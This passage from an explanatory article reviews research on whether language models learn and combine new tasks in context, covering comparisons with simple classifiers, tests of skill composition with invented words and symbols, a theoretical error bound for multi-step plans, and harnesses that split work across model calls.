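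For five of the tasks, de Wynter also trained a nearest-neighbour classifier, a decision tree and a small neural network, and reported the best of the three:

| Task | Average of the language models | Best language model | Best simple classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of zeros even? | 80% | 90% | 95% (neural network) |
| Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 96% | 87% (nearest neighbours) |
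| Is one half the reverse of the other? | 61% | 77% | 72% (nearest neighbours) |
| Do these stack operations give this result? | 73% | 92% | 72% (nearest neighbours) |
| Is this vending machine balance right? | 81% | 94% | 84% (decision tree) |

The averages are for whichever style of prompt and number of examples worked best, and some leave out models that ran out of space.

The simple classifiers beat the average language model on three of the five tasks, but they beat the best one only on the first. The comparison is also unfair to the language models, which were given at most 100 examples, while the classifiers had 2,000. Nor do the results show that the language models were matching examples, since nearest neighbours beat their average on only one task, and a model can score below a classifier for many reasons.

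De Wynter also replaced the instructions with random words. The models started badly but nearly caught up once they had enough examples. Accuracy usually peaked at 50 to 100 examples. Accuracy also fell as the test inputs became less like the examples, most steeply when the prompt asked for written reasoning. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a real but fragile form of learning, which relies on statistical regularities in the prompt.

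That conclusion may not hold for current models. The models in these studies date mostly from 2023 and 2024, several generations before late-2026 models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. De Wynter excluded reasoning models, and expects them to do better on these tasks but keep some of the same weaknesses.

### When examples of the parts get in the way

A model that combines what the prompt shows should benefit from seeing the parts of a compound task. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* tested this with 12 open models, from the first Llama models to Llama 3.3 70B and two models distilled from DeepSeek. In one of its nine compound tasks, an asterisk means "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign means "swap the words":

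| Kind of example | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | * Dry Lie | Wet Stand |
| Swap | Sad Less # | Less Sad |
| Both | * Eager Proud # | Humble Listless |

The query "* Rich Humble #" should give "Proud Poor". The models had surely already learned the opposites of common words, but they had to learn from the prompt what the symbols meant.

More examples of the compound task helped, as expected, but more examples of the simple tasks usually hurt performance. Llama 13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5 per cent when the number of examples of each simple task rose from 2 to 30.

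The errors suggest that this happened because the models matched the query to one kind of example and applied only that example's operation. They often carried out just one of the two operations, and did so more often when the prompt contained more examples of it. The match depended mainly on the symbols. When the familiar symbols were removed from the compound examples and the query, extra simple examples made little difference.

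Writing out the intermediate step didn't reliably fix the problem. For "* Grow Respect #", a model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect #" and then gave "Respect Grow". It had applied both operations in the second step, when only the swap remained.

The researchers then marked where each example belonged. They treated a simple example as a compound one with a missing step, so that the swap example became

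Step 1: ??? Step 2: Sad Less # Step 3: Less Sad

*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* reports that this format improved on the plain prompt for 11 of the 12 models. With 30 examples of each simple task and two of the compound one, accuracy averaged over the models was 64 per cent for plain prompts, 67 with ordinary written steps and 73 with the marked steps. Many of these models could therefore use the parts once the prompt showed how they fitted together, but often could not work that out for themselves.

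By contrast, the small networks that Lee and colleagues trained on nested exponentials did learn to use examples of the parts. Their training had rewarded them for this thousands of times, while training on ordinary text may rarely do so. The study didn't test GPT-5 or any other frontier model.

### A test that separates copying from combining

The cleanest test of pretrained models so far comes from Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*. Each prompt defines a small invented language:

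| Meaning | Word |
|---|---|
| small *dap* | dap-il |
| big *trum* | trum-or |
| one *fen* | fen-um |
| many *pab* | pab-nak |
| small, one *gib* | gib-il-um |
| small, many *vok* | vok-il-nak |
| big, one *zud* | zud-or-um |
| big, many *wug* | ? |

The correct answer is "wug-or-nak". A model that copied the endings of the closest example, "zud-or-um", would answer "wug-or-um". No example contains both "or" and "nak", so the model has to take the two endings from different examples. Because the endings change with every prompt, the model can't have stored them.

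Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities that 17 open models gave to these two answers. Six models strongly favoured the copied answer, eight strongly favoured the correct one, and three fell in between. Size didn't determine which answer a model favoured. Pythia-12B copied, while the newer Qwen3-1.7B combined, despite having about a seventh as many parameters.

The researchers also blocked the model's attention to single words in the prompt. In the copying models, blocking the misleading ending "um" affected the answer more than blocking the word "many" in the query, whereas in the combining models, blocking "many" had a much larger effect. These results are better evidence than accuracy alone because they show which part of the prompt controlled the answer.

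Saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different stages of pretraining show how the ability developed. The query word began to outweigh the misleading ending between 336 and 630 billion training tokens. Accuracy on a four-way choice did not reveal this change, since it rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens. The model could write the correct word without a list of options at about 3.6 trillion.

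Further training could teach a copying model to combine. Yang and colleagues continued to train SmolLM2-1.7B on text in which 3 per cent of the documents defined endings and then asked for combinations of them. After 50 million tokens the model had almost stopped preferring the copied answer, and by the end it wrote the correct word nearly every time. In a smaller model, penalising the attention heads that favoured copying weakened the wrong answer but didn't produce the right one.

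The same kind of training didn't bring general gains on other tests of composition when given to five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and two of them got worse at SCAN commands. Different exercises, which required the model to apply a definition from a rewritten document, raised accuracy on classification with made-up labels by up to 17.6 percentage points but didn't help with the invented endings. Attaching labels and combining endings thus seem to be separate skills, which is another reason not to infer from success with random labels that a model can combine endings.

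*From Context to Skills* (2026) evaluated newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on CL-bench, a collection of 1,899 tasks whose prompts contain material that shouldn't have been in the models' training data. These prompts are much closer to real work than lists of bits or invented endings. But CL-bench grades answers against expert-written checklists, so a good score shows that a model used the new material, but not whether it selected a known task or assembled a new one.

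### Solving an unfamiliar task through familiar steps

Tong, Zeng and Zhang's theory of October 2026 treats a language model as choosing among its training tasks. More examples can't add a new task to that set, but the model can still complete one by following a supplied plan of familiar steps. If the plan has $K$ steps and the prompt contains $N$ worked examples, the error in the probability of the correct final answer is at most

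$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\beta_k e^{-\alpha_k N} + \varepsilon^{(k)}(N)\right].$$

The first term is the risk of mistaking step $k$ for another familiar task. It shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, at a rate $\alpha_k$ that depends on how well the examples distinguish the candidate tasks. The second term is the gap between the real model and the idealised one, which more examples don't necessarily reduce. If the two terms sum to 0.01 at every step, the bound for ten steps is 0.1.

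Tong and colleagues illustrate the rate with countries and cities. "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris" fits both "capital" and "largest city", so it does little to distinguish them. "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul" rules out "capital". In an experiment on naming a country's sport, Qwen3-235B was 60 per cent accurate with eight examples that pointed to one rule and 20 per cent accurate with eight ambiguous ones.

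They also tested Llama 3.2 3B with plans for adding seven-digit numbers. One plan used only operations they had trained the model on, such as six-digit addition. Another required seven-digit additions along the way and did worse than asking for the answer directly, so a plan helps only if the model can carry out its steps.

We can't use the theory to determine whether real models need such plans, because it assumes that a model can only choose among training tasks. The results with random labels and invented endings cast doubt on that assumption. The theory does show how a system could solve a new task even if the model inside it only matched tasks.

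### Does the model compose, or the software around it?

Many current systems run a language model inside a "harness", software that decides what each call to the model sees and what happens to its output. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies a harness in which the main model never reads a long document directly. Instead, it writes a program that splits the document, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model and combines the results. The aim is to keep each call familiar to the model even when the whole task is unfamiliar.

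Qwen3-30B was trained on short tasks, with and without harnesses, and tested on versions 2 to 64 times longer. Without a harness, the model improved on the short tasks but much less on the long ones. With the program-writing harness, results on the long tasks rose roughly in step with those on the short ones. Training also carried over between subjects when the same plan worked for both, for example from finding documents in a similar writing style to finding similar mathematics problems.

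The system as a whole clearly composes, but ordinary code repeats the steps and joins the results. Each call to the model handles a small, familiar piece, possibly by matching. Only the choice of plan could count as composition by the model, and in the tests on longer documents, the model largely matched the new task to a plan from training. With harnesses that kept the document out of the main model's prompt, the programs for long tasks closely resembled successful ones from training, and the software carried them out at greater length.

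Plans from simple tasks transferred less well to harder benchmarks. Training on the short tasks raised the newer Qwen3.8-27B's average score on eight such benchmarks only from 46.1 to 48.5. A more targeted method raised it to 58.5, but much of the planning then came from Claude Opus 5.5, which studied separate examples from each benchmark and proposed a program for solving them. Zhang and colleagues trained the model on artificial tasks that the same program could solve.

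They also tested whether this trained model could combine plans it had learned. They chained four tasks so that the answer to each unlocked the next. Working in a single transcript, the model completed all four tasks 55 per cent of the time. When given a hint to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the system after each answer, it completed 47 per cent of the chains. After training on examples of doing this, it completed 78 per cent.
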